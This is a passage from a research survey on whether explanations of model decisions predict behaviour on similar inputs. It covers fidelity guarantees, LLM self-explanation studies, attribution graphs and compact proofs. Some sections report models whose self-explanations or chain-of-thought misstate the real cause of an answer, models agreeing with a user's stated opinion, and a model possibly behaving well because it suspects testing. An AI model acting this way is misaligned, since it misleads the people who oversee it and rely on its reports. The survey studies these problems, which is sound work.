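Dhurandhar and colleagues obtained more encouraging results on credit records with 23 features. LIME explanations for about a tenth of the records were enough to cover the rest, and they usually met the fidelity threshold for the records they covered. However, the researchers counted a record as covered if the 60% of its features that LIME ranked highest fell inside the box, while the formal guarantee requires all of its features to fall inside.

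Fidelity also does not guarantee consistent treatment. If the explanation predicts a 40% chance of approval and may be off by up to 25 percentage points, the model's output could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender might approve some people in the box and refuse others.

An auditor can avoid this problem by replacing the explanation with a constant, such as the applicant's own score. The auditor then searches for the largest box in which nobody's score differs much from hers. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that this is the established problem of certifying a model's robustness, which involves no explanation. It is the more direct test for an auditor who only wants to know whether similar people get similar scores.

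### Guarantees that hold on average

Learning theory offers a weaker guarantee that applies to new cases from the whole population. Jeffrey Li and colleagues, whose work AIhub describes, study methods that fit all their local explanations to one fixed dataset. These explanations might fit the cases in that dataset well but fail on others, just as a model can overfit its training data.

Li and colleagues measure this by taking a real case x, choosing a nearby case x′, and using the explanation of x′ to predict the model's output for x. This is close to what an applicant does when she learns from a neighbour's explanation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that with high probability

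average squared error on new cases ≤ average squared error on the dataset + ρ · R

Here R is the Rademacher complexity of the simple rules used as explanations. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of cases in the dataset. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and √m if they are completely separate.

In a simple setting where every neighbourhood holds the same share of the data, ρ is one divided by the square root of that share. With 10,000 cases and neighbourhoods that hold 1% of them, ρ is 10 and ρ/√m is 0.1. If each neighbourhood holds only one of the 10,000 cases, ρ is 100 and ρ/√m is 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. The deciding factor is the number of cases in each neighbourhood, as it was for the auditors who checked explanations against other people's decisions.

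Larger neighbourhoods reduce ρ but make it harder for a simple rule to fit the model. Experiments with neural networks on standard tabular datasets suggest that some neighbourhood sizes can offer a reasonable compromise. At those sizes, the explanations still fitted well and ρ grew only about as fast as m^0.2, so the bound would tighten as the dataset grew. For data with many features, though, the bounds become "prohibitively large", according to AIhub.

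Like an average of local losses, an average error can be small even when there are a few serious exceptions. That may be acceptable for predicting typical decisions, but not for ruling out a dangerous exception.

### Similar cases outside the region, and wrong answers inside it

The regions these guarantees cover, like the neighbourhoods LIME uses, may leave out cases that people would call similar. Moving a photograph one pixel to the side changes many of its pixel values, often by far more than 6%, although people would see the same picture. A proof that allows only small changes in brightness does not cover the shifted photograph.

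A region can also include cases that nobody would call similar. For example, when Ribeiro and colleagues applied the anchor method to images, it created composite pictures that each kept part of a beagle. The network predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence for some of them, including ones with a human body or an underwater scene. They say that realistic alterations are still hard to find in some fields.

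Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest searching for boxes in a compressed representation of the data that another model has learned. A small step in that representation might correspond to a more natural change in the picture, such as a slight shift. Someone would still have to check that the representation puts cases close together when they are similar in the ways that matter for the task. If a regulator could supply a measure of that similarity, a verifier could in principle use it to define the region, and the guarantee would then directly address whether similar cases are treated alike. However, Dwork and colleagues found such a measure hard to justify.

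Like individual fairness, these guarantees don't ensure that a decision is right. If a lender refuses everybody, the empty rule is an anchor with 100% precision and 100% coverage, a sufficient explanation doesn't need to fix any features, and the trust region for "refused" has no limit.

Real models can come close to this. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a system that answers questions about pictures, using a picture of a dog. The anchor for one answer was the word "What", because the system answered "dog" to nearly any question that contained it, even when asked what floor was featured in the picture. In the rearrest data, one anchor covered unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. The model treated these men alike with high precision, predicting that they would be rearrested, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using it for bail decisions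 would be unfair. The anchors were useful in both cases because they exposed a fault. But a guarantee that the same output will recur is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the output is right.

### How large a model the proofs can handle

Anchors and trust regions only require running the model, so in principle they can be used on models of any size. Proofs are much more limited by size. De Palma and colleagues needed roughly an hour or more per image for a network with 17.2 million parameters, even though its developers had trained it to be easy to verify. They describe such networks as small compared with those used in many real applications. They also tested only one family of networks, whose units are particularly easy to verify.

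Developers could choose models that make proofs easier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies models that add up the outputs of small networks, each of which uses a single feature. The verifier can examine each network separately, so the number of queries grows logarithmically instead of linearly or exponentially. This method produced minimal explanations on standard benchmarks where earlier algorithms failed. But a model that only adds up separate effects cannot, for example, make the effect of a debt on the score depend on the applicant's income.

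Researchers have also begun to prove properties of language models, on a very small scale. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) examines a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. To make verification possible, the researchers first removed one type of operation from the model and replaced some of its components with short programs. They then verified a mechanism with three connections that closes quotation marks, over a list of 1,280 prompts. They state that they do not aim to verify arbitrary language models from end to end. Someone who reads a chatbot's explanation of one answer therefore has no such proof, and must judge what that explanation implies about the next answer.

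## Whether an explanation of one answer predicts the answers to similar questions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can explain their own answers in ordinary English. These self-explanations come without a proof or a stated range of inputs to which they apply, but they might still help people guess how the model will answer a similar question. Researchers can test this by comparing people's guesses with the model's actual answers.

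### Measuring what an explanation adds

The tests measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read an explanation of one output predicts the model's outputs on altered inputs. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Researchers alter the question, for example by changing a patient's age.
3. An observer, who may be a person or another model, sees the original question, the answer and the altered question, and predicts the model's new answer.
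4. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
5. Researchers run the model on the altered question and score both predictions.

The result that counts is how much the explanation improves the observer's accuracy. High accuracy alone proves little, because many small alterations leave the answer unchanged and an observer can often be right by predicting the same answer again. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

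normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 percentage points and the normalised gain is one third, because the error rate falls from 30% to 20%.

Mayne and colleagues treat this as a measure of faithfulness, but an explanation can be faithful without helping anyone predict other decisions. In the loan example, Model B's gradient was exactly right for the refused applicant, yet it would have led an observer to expect a refusal for the neighbour on £31,000, who got the loan. A high score also doesn't show that similar cases are treated alike. If a lender favoured people born in March and disclosed this in its explanations, observers could easily predict its decisions.

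### Early tests

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors, their if-then rules with a known error rate, on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions, then received one explanation and later a second. Before and after each round, they predicted the model's output on ten random new cases, and could answer "I don't know". The students did a similar exercise for a system that answers questions about pictures. The table shows how many of their predictions were right and, in brackets, the share of cases for which they made a prediction.

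| Model's task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict income | 55% (80%) | 68% (89%) | 100% (43%) |
| Predict rearrest | 83% (64%) | 98% (55%) | 98% (25%) |
| Answer questions about picture 1 | 62% (40%) | 58% (72%) | 93% (32%) |
| Answer questions about picture 2 | 68% (31%) | 76% (54%) | 99% (27%) |

Anchors helped mainly by showing students when not to guess. Without an explanation, students predicted the income model's output correctly in about 44% of all cases and wrongly in about 36%. With one anchor, they were right almost as often as before and made no wrong predictions. With LIME, they were right in about 61% of all cases and wrong in 28%. For the first picture, LIME made students far more willing to predict but slightly less accurate.

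After students saw a second anchor for the income model, they made predictions in 62% of cases, but their accuracy fell to 87%. The new cases were random, so the study did not test whether an explanation of one case predicts the outputs for similar cases.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, credit Hase and Bansal (2020) with distinguishing that kind of test from counterfactual simulation, in which the observer predicts how the model will answer an altered version of the explained input. Chen and colleagues (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations of their own answers and found that these explanations did not consistently predict the models' answers to the altered questions.

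Mayne and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues measured prediction accuracy only when observers had the explanations, so their results cannot show how much the explanations helped. Some of the altered questions also tested general knowledge. In one example, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer must know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which an explanation about hummingbirds would not be expected to include.

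### Self-explanations of simple decisions

The strongest evidence that self-explanations help comes from Mayne and colleagues. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The models answered yes-or-no questions based on seven standard datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee was about to leave, and whether a car should swerve into one group of pedestrians to spare another.

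Mayne and colleagues took most of their altered questions from other real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Earlier researchers had inserted random words or let a language model make the edits, which could produce medically impossible patients. The final test had 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset, with five smaller or cheaper models as observers.

Explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' average accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points depending on the model, which is a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. The result held when the researchers changed the observers, the prompts and the number of features that could differ.

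The benefit varied by subject, with an average normalised gain of 42.8% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations had no detectable effect or made predictions worse. Larger models did not reliably give better explanations once they passed a modest level of ability.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well an observer would do if they always knew the model's most likely answer. The normalised gain was 35.6% out of an estimated maximum of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, and 34.9% out of 91% for Gemma-3-27B. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the explanations or from how the observers used them.

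### People gained more confidence than accuracy

People who rely on explanations may read them differently from a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and models as observers. They took yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and created follow-up questions in seven ways. Some follow-ups replaced a word with a related one, changed "all" to "some", added a relevant fact or changed an assumption behind the question. Three language models wrote the others.

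In the human part of the study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups on 50 questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the improvement amounts to about 14 more correct predictions and may well be chance. Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and models, which is too strong for the human results. Accuracy rose by six points when the follow-up added a fact, but did not change on questions written by one language model and fell by two points on those written by another.

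The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped when GPT-4 had stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, and helped less when the follow-up changed a condition GPT-4 had not discussed. For example, GPT-4 explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align", and a volunteer could not tell whether GPT-4 would give the same answer once the conditions changed. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer wrongly relied on that comparison to predict its answer about police officers.

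Model observers gained much more from the explanations. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Some of the weaker model's gain may have come from guessing more often, because the models first had to decide whether they could infer an answer. Without explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5% on questions with an added fact, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

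Explanations also made the model observers less likely to assume that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. When that answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up, they became 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to predict the same answer. But the model observers' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A large gain for model observers is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit too.

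### Learning about the model or about the question

An explanation may help an observer by showing how the model makes decisions, or by helping the observer work out a sensible answer. A regulator learns about the model only from the first kind of help.

Mayne and colleagues separated the two by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations worked slightly better. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models, so models without access to the inner workings of the one they were explaining provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The differences for the other four families were smaller. Mayne and colleagues take the advantage of self-explanations as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

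Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, using 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

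| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 16.9 | 14.7 | 9.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| A fluent rewrite of the most influential evidence | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The word that most influenced the answer | −0.3 | 0.6 | −1.1 |

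Step-by-step reasoning, often called a chain of thought, was by far the most useful type of explanation. In one case, a model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. Given this reasoning, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded, but without it, GPT-5 mini had predicted that the model would give a date.

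Much of this benefit remained when the reasoning came from a different model than the one being predicted. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's own answers, and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task. The follow-up was another question about the same passage, picked at random, so this experiment is weaker evidence about closely similar cases than an experiment that changes a patient's age.

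Poché and colleagues show that language models acting as observers can predict a classifier's outputs well while making little use of the explanation. The classifiers sorted texts into categories, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. Each classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so an observer that always chose the correct category would score 50%. On several datasets, an observer that knew only the names of the categories scored over 70%, so it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's wrong answers.

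Adding explanations changed few of the observers' predictions, and the quality of the explanations often made little difference. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the "dentist" category with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another offered academic words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Observers scored 71.2% with either method.

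Researchers have replaced category names with labels such as "Class 1" to try to stop observers from solving the task themselves. Poché and colleagues found that explanations then score well for revealing the hidden names. An "explanation" that only revealed these names scored higher than every real method they compared it with.

Explanations helped the observers more when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so these results don't show that the observers ignored them. The observers were also fairly small models that did not reason step by step, and stronger models might use the explanations better. Still, a study's scores mean little without a no-explanation baseline and a check for leaked answers.

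### Surprising behaviour in real conversations

People are most likely to want an explanation when a model does something they didn't expect. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected such cases by running models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator picked out unexpected behaviour, edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

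In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code that produces random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. A programmer would consider the two requests equivalent, so the model clearly failed to treat similar cases alike.

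Karvonen and colleagues turned experiments like this into claims that a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Five observers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims with and without the model's explanation of its behaviour. There were 1,497 claims about the small model Qwen3-8B and 1,076 about the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

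Neither model's explanations improved the observers' predictions. The strongest observers had less room to improve because they already predicted well from the conversation alone. In the same paper's main experiment, Opus 4.8 rated a random true claim about Qwen3-8B as more likely than a random false one about 81% of the time.

A model's step-by-step reasoning can also give the wrong cause for its answer. When an investigator asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. Its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Anyone who believed the model's reasoning would have expected the order not to matter.

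### Training models to give explanations that predict

Developers could train models to explain themselves better. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when an observer can use its reasoning to predict its answer to an altered question. In their main experiments they add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers, and run the model with and without it. If the reasoning doesn't let the observer predict the answer given without the cue, the model rewrites the reasoning. Training then makes successful reasoning more likely and misleading reasoning less likely.

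This worked well for cues like those in training. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, an observer could detect that a cue had changed the answer in 87% of cases, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Across datasets, a score that combines detections and false alarms typically rose by about 35 points.

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a person says they ate their husband's last donut and asks whether this was wrong, adding that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed. The reasoning it wrote mentioned the person's opinion but not its effect on the answer. After training, the model wrote that it would normally say the action was wrong but would adjust its answer to match the person's view. This explanation is much better, but the model still treats two people with the same story differently if they express different opinions. Hase and Potts state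 that their method trains models to disclose a cue's influence but does not discourage them from following it.

Gains were much smaller when questions were altered in more varied ways, such as asking the same question about something else or replacing "most" with "least". Training improved observers' accuracy by about two points. On two of four datasets, observers who never saw the reasoning also improved, because the model's answers had become more consistent. That consistency isn't evidence that the explanations improved, though a regulator might welcome it. A fifth dataset, which mainly tests knowledge, showed no gain.

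Training also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. The combined score rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, and from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between training on cues and training on the more varied alterations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of their investigators' reports so that the models would name the causes of their behaviour and the edits that would change it. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. The models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and the strongest observers would have done better to rely on the conversation. The researchers suggest that their test may understate what the models learned. When a behaviour had one clear trigger, trained models mentioned it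 more often, but the researchers consider this result preliminary because the same process produced the training data and the test.

Asking about a specific edit worked better than asking for a general explanation. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved substantially and did about as well as Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well, so the experiment gave no evidence of the privileged self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report.

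### Why the results differ

The kind of alteration probably explains most of the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues describe each heart patient with nine facts and alter one or two of them, so a model that names three or four facts as important covers many of the possible changes. In an open conversation, the answer might depend on a variable name, a turn of phrase or the order of a list, and the model may not mention it. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that this difference in tasks may be why their results are less favourable. Hase and Potts found the same contrast with a single training method, which gained about 35 points on planted cues and two on varied alterations.

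How much an explanation helps also depends on the observer. A weak observer benefits from almost any relevant information, while a strong one can often predict the answer without help, so a wrong explanation can spoil more of its correct predictions. Hong and Roth's stronger model gained half as much as the weaker one. As the models that monitor other models become more capable, they may therefore gain less from the same explanations.

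Some answers are also harder than others to predict from an explanation of a similar answer. A model that applies a rule to one patient may well apply it to the next, but its explanation of one historical fact reveals little about which other facts it will state correctly. Moral dilemmas had the lowest gain in Mayne and colleagues' study, even though a moral principle should in theory be easy to apply to similar cases.

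Together, the studies provide good evidence that self-explanations contain information about simple decisions based on a short list of facts. The evidence is much weaker for open-ended conversations, and there is only weak evidence that explanations help people.

### Why a good average can hide a dangerous exception

In one of the moral dilemmas, a model's explanation would have led a reader to expect the wrong answer to a nearly identical question. GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men, even though its explanation had implied that the pedestrians' sex made no difference. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

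Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and in 6% to 8% for leading models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. On average, though, these models' explanations improved predictions.

When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not. The misleading explanations therefore did not look like attempts to hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the facts most relevant to the task.

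Much rarer exceptions would hardly affect the average. Model B's hidden approvals made up only about 2% of the cases its lender's explanation covered, so an observer who believed that explanation would still score about 98%. A test may also miss the exception. If a model behaves dangerously in one case in 100,000, a random test of 7,000 pairs has only about a 7% chance of including such a case. Mayne and colleagues accept that such an average may not give enough assurance when safety depends on the worst case. They also don't know whether their results would hold for a model with a reason to misreport its reasoning, since the models they studied had no clear incentive to do so.

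Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the model could ask it the altered question directly. Explanations would be most valuable where no such check exists, such as determining whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that someone was testing it. No edit to the prompt cleanly settles this, so experiments of this kind cannot measure how reliable the explanations are in such cases.

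## Whether looking inside the model removes the problem

Most of the explanations discussed so far come from running a model on chosen inputs or from the model's own account of its answer. One might object that the problem lies in these methods. Anyone who could read Model B's formula would see the bump without having to think of testing the neighbour on £31,000. Similarly, a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how likely it is to give each possible answer to any prompt.

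Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as a model hiding its aims. It also warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. The weights determine the model's output for every input, but the best-known explanations that researchers extract from them each cover only one prompt.

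### How researchers make an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to produce one piece of output, usually a word or part of a word, for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for making these graphs, developed at the AI company Anthropic.

A language model passes text through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between words, and a block of artificial neurons then transforms the information at each word. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore proceed as follows:

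1. They train a substitute for the blocks of neurons. Its components, called features, number up to 30 million for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only a few hundred are active at any one word. Many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital".
2. They run the original model on one prompt.
3. They hold the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale each layer's signals, at their values for that prompt. They also add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, so that the two now match exactly on this prompt.
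4. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
5. They remove the features and links that had little influence. This typically cuts the number of features to a tenth and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

Holding the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed makes the fourth step simple, because contributions then add up. The strength of the link from a feature s to a later feature t is

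A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is on this prompt, and w(s → t) is the effect on t of one unit of that activity. The total input to t is the sum of the links that lead into it.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out the last digit from 6 + 9. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in the original model. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed but the rough size did not.

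### What ties the graph to its prompt

Every step after the first depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. A gradient has the same limitation. Without the corrections and fixed values, their best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Even on the original prompt, the corrected substitute can respond differently from the model when researchers alter a feature, and the differences grow from layer to layer.

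Holding the attention patterns fixed can hide the most important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B beside the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because the model had used attention to select that option. The graph therefore could not show whether the model would still answer correctly if the options were reordered.

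The graph also leaves out inactive features. Suppose the lender's model were a network that computed Model B's bump with a feature that is active only for applicants with an income near £31,000 and debts near £25,000. That feature would be inactive for the refused applicant on £30,000, so her graph could be the same under Model A and Model B. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose "can't answer" features become inactive when it recognises a name. To find these features, the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin.

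### The same question with one extra word

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared graphs for prompts that differed by a single word. They took 900 questions from standard tests of science, arithmetic and academic subjects, and added one word to the end of each. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting, with three degrees of insult. None of these words changes the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that seven models answered correctly.

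| Model | No added word | Polite word | Random word | Strongest insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

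The models had to answer with a single token, the unit of text they process, which left no room to write out their reasoning first. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant, so the table probably overstates the problem for ordinary use.

The researchers then made attribution graphs for three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. For each question, they measured how much each feature's activation varied as the added word changed, and how much the feature influenced the answer. They called the quarter of features whose activation varied least "core" and the quarter whose activation varied most "variant".

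On the science questions, adding random words raised the average activation of variant features by 155% and their influence by 55%. Adding the strongest insults raised them by 163% and 70%. Core features became less active and less influential, but the declines were statistically significant only for the two stronger degrees of insult. The pattern was less clear elsewhere. For example, variant features lost influence on the academic questions when the added word was random or mildly insulting.

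The rise in activation partly reflects how the researchers defined the groups, since they picked variant features for their unstable activation. The change in influence is a fairer test, and it differed much less between the groups, averaging 49% for variant features, 45% for features picked at random and 40% for core features. Even the features with the most stable activation therefore affected the answer quite differently after one irrelevant word was added. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the extra word diverts computation from stable reasoning, but they caution against treating their graphs as definitive causal explanations.

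Other researchers have found more stability. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced the components that models use to rate texts before and after rewording the instructions. The two sets always overlapped by more than 45%, although the links between components changed more. In an example from *Query Circuits* (2025), where each circuit was limited to 500 links, 66 links appeared in every circuit traced for one query and in the circuit for the whole task. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that graphs for different prompts share a core of features but differ at the edges.

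A core shared across prompts is evidence that a model handles them in broadly the same way. But if the model answers two of them differently, the cause must lie in the parts that differ, which some methods discard. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which looks for where a model stores a fact, combines graphs for several phrasings and drops any feature that moves in opposite directions across them. That is sensible for locating a fact, but an auditor looking for inconsistent treatment would want to see those features.

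### Describing groups of features and testing them

Comparing many graphs by hand is slow. Birardi and Paulo's *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026) cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one. The graphs that people read may also be unusually clear. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model helped narrow 1,000 graphs to ten for manual review, and the researchers found two of those interesting.

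Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the whole process. Their system works directly with a model's neurons, calculating which words in the prompt activated each neuron in a graph and which possible next words that neuron made more or less likely. It then groups neurons that play similar roles across a set of prompts. One language model generates descriptions of each group, another predicts the group's behaviour from each description, and the system keeps the description that gives the best predictions. On eight groups that people had already identified, its descriptions of what activates a group scored about as well as a human expert's (0.77 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect), and its descriptions of a group's effect on the output scored better (0.81 against 0.65).

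Arora and colleagues tested the groups by changing their activity. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group that the system had labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most other groups had little effect.

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes leads the same model to give dangerous medical advice. Earlier researchers had written 150 variants with similar meanings, and the share of harmful replies ranged from 0% to 88.5% across them. Arora and colleagues found a group of 13 neurons that seemed to steer the model towards safer replies. Switching the group off raised the share of harmful replies to the original prompt from 28% to 88%, though about a fifth of the replies became incoherent. Across the variants, the group's contribution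 had a correlation of −0.70 with the share of harmful replies, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. This result is much more informative about similar prompts than a single graph could be, but it took many variants to establish.

Interventions also need a comparison group. Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma-2-2B name the capital of a different state by suppressing features for one state and amplifying those for another. At standard settings, this removed the original answer in 93% of cases, but doing the same with randomly chosen features removed it in 83%. Removing an answer is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the right components. Producing a particular new answer is much harder. With the best combination of features and strength for each pair of states, the chosen features did so for 73% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features.

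### Evidence from many prompts

These experiments also support the other side of the argument. If a component plays the same role in many prompts, and changing it has the predicted effect, we can reasonably expect it to play that role in similar prompts. Birardi and Paulo identify a feature's role from its responses to several related prompts. In the Dallas prompt, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is". Across five other prompts, it responded to the word just before "capital", which suggests that it helped the model say "capital". They also compared features across five phrasings for each of 97 people, places and other items, and found far more overlap than expected by chance.

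For a small enough task, researchers can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how features respond to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some links between these features come directly from the weights and are the same for every prompt. For example, a feature for "6 + 9" promotes answers that end in 5 whatever the other digits are, which is a claim about a whole class of sums.

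Such claims are harder to establish for ordinary language. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but no single feature was active in all twelve. Even a well-tested component might not always determine the output, because another part of the model could override it. Ruling that out requires a limit on how much the parts omitted from the explanation can change the output.

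### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtain such a limit by assuming that the unexplained parts of a model reduce its accuracy as much as possible. Their proofs give a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas the verifiers described earlier prove that one decision holds within a stated region.

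Researchers trained 151 small models to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible lists. Each model had a single layer, with attention but no blocks of neurons, and on average the models were right on 99.92% of lists. They used a simple mechanism, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down and then copying the number that received the most.

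The model's structure makes it possible to check far fewer lists. For example, to prove that the model is right about 12, 30, 50, 7, it is enough to check simpler lists such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 30, 30, 50, 7, because attention averages its inputs. Shorter proofs rely more on the mechanism and assume that small leftover effects do as much harm as possible.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
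|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It leaves about 790,000 lists unproved, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. It guarantees the right answer for every other list, including lists that nobody has run. A local explanation cannot provide that guarantee, but the proof does, at least for this task. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees when the explanation matched the model more closely, so the strength of the guarantee can be used to test the explanation.

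### How far these proofs have scaled

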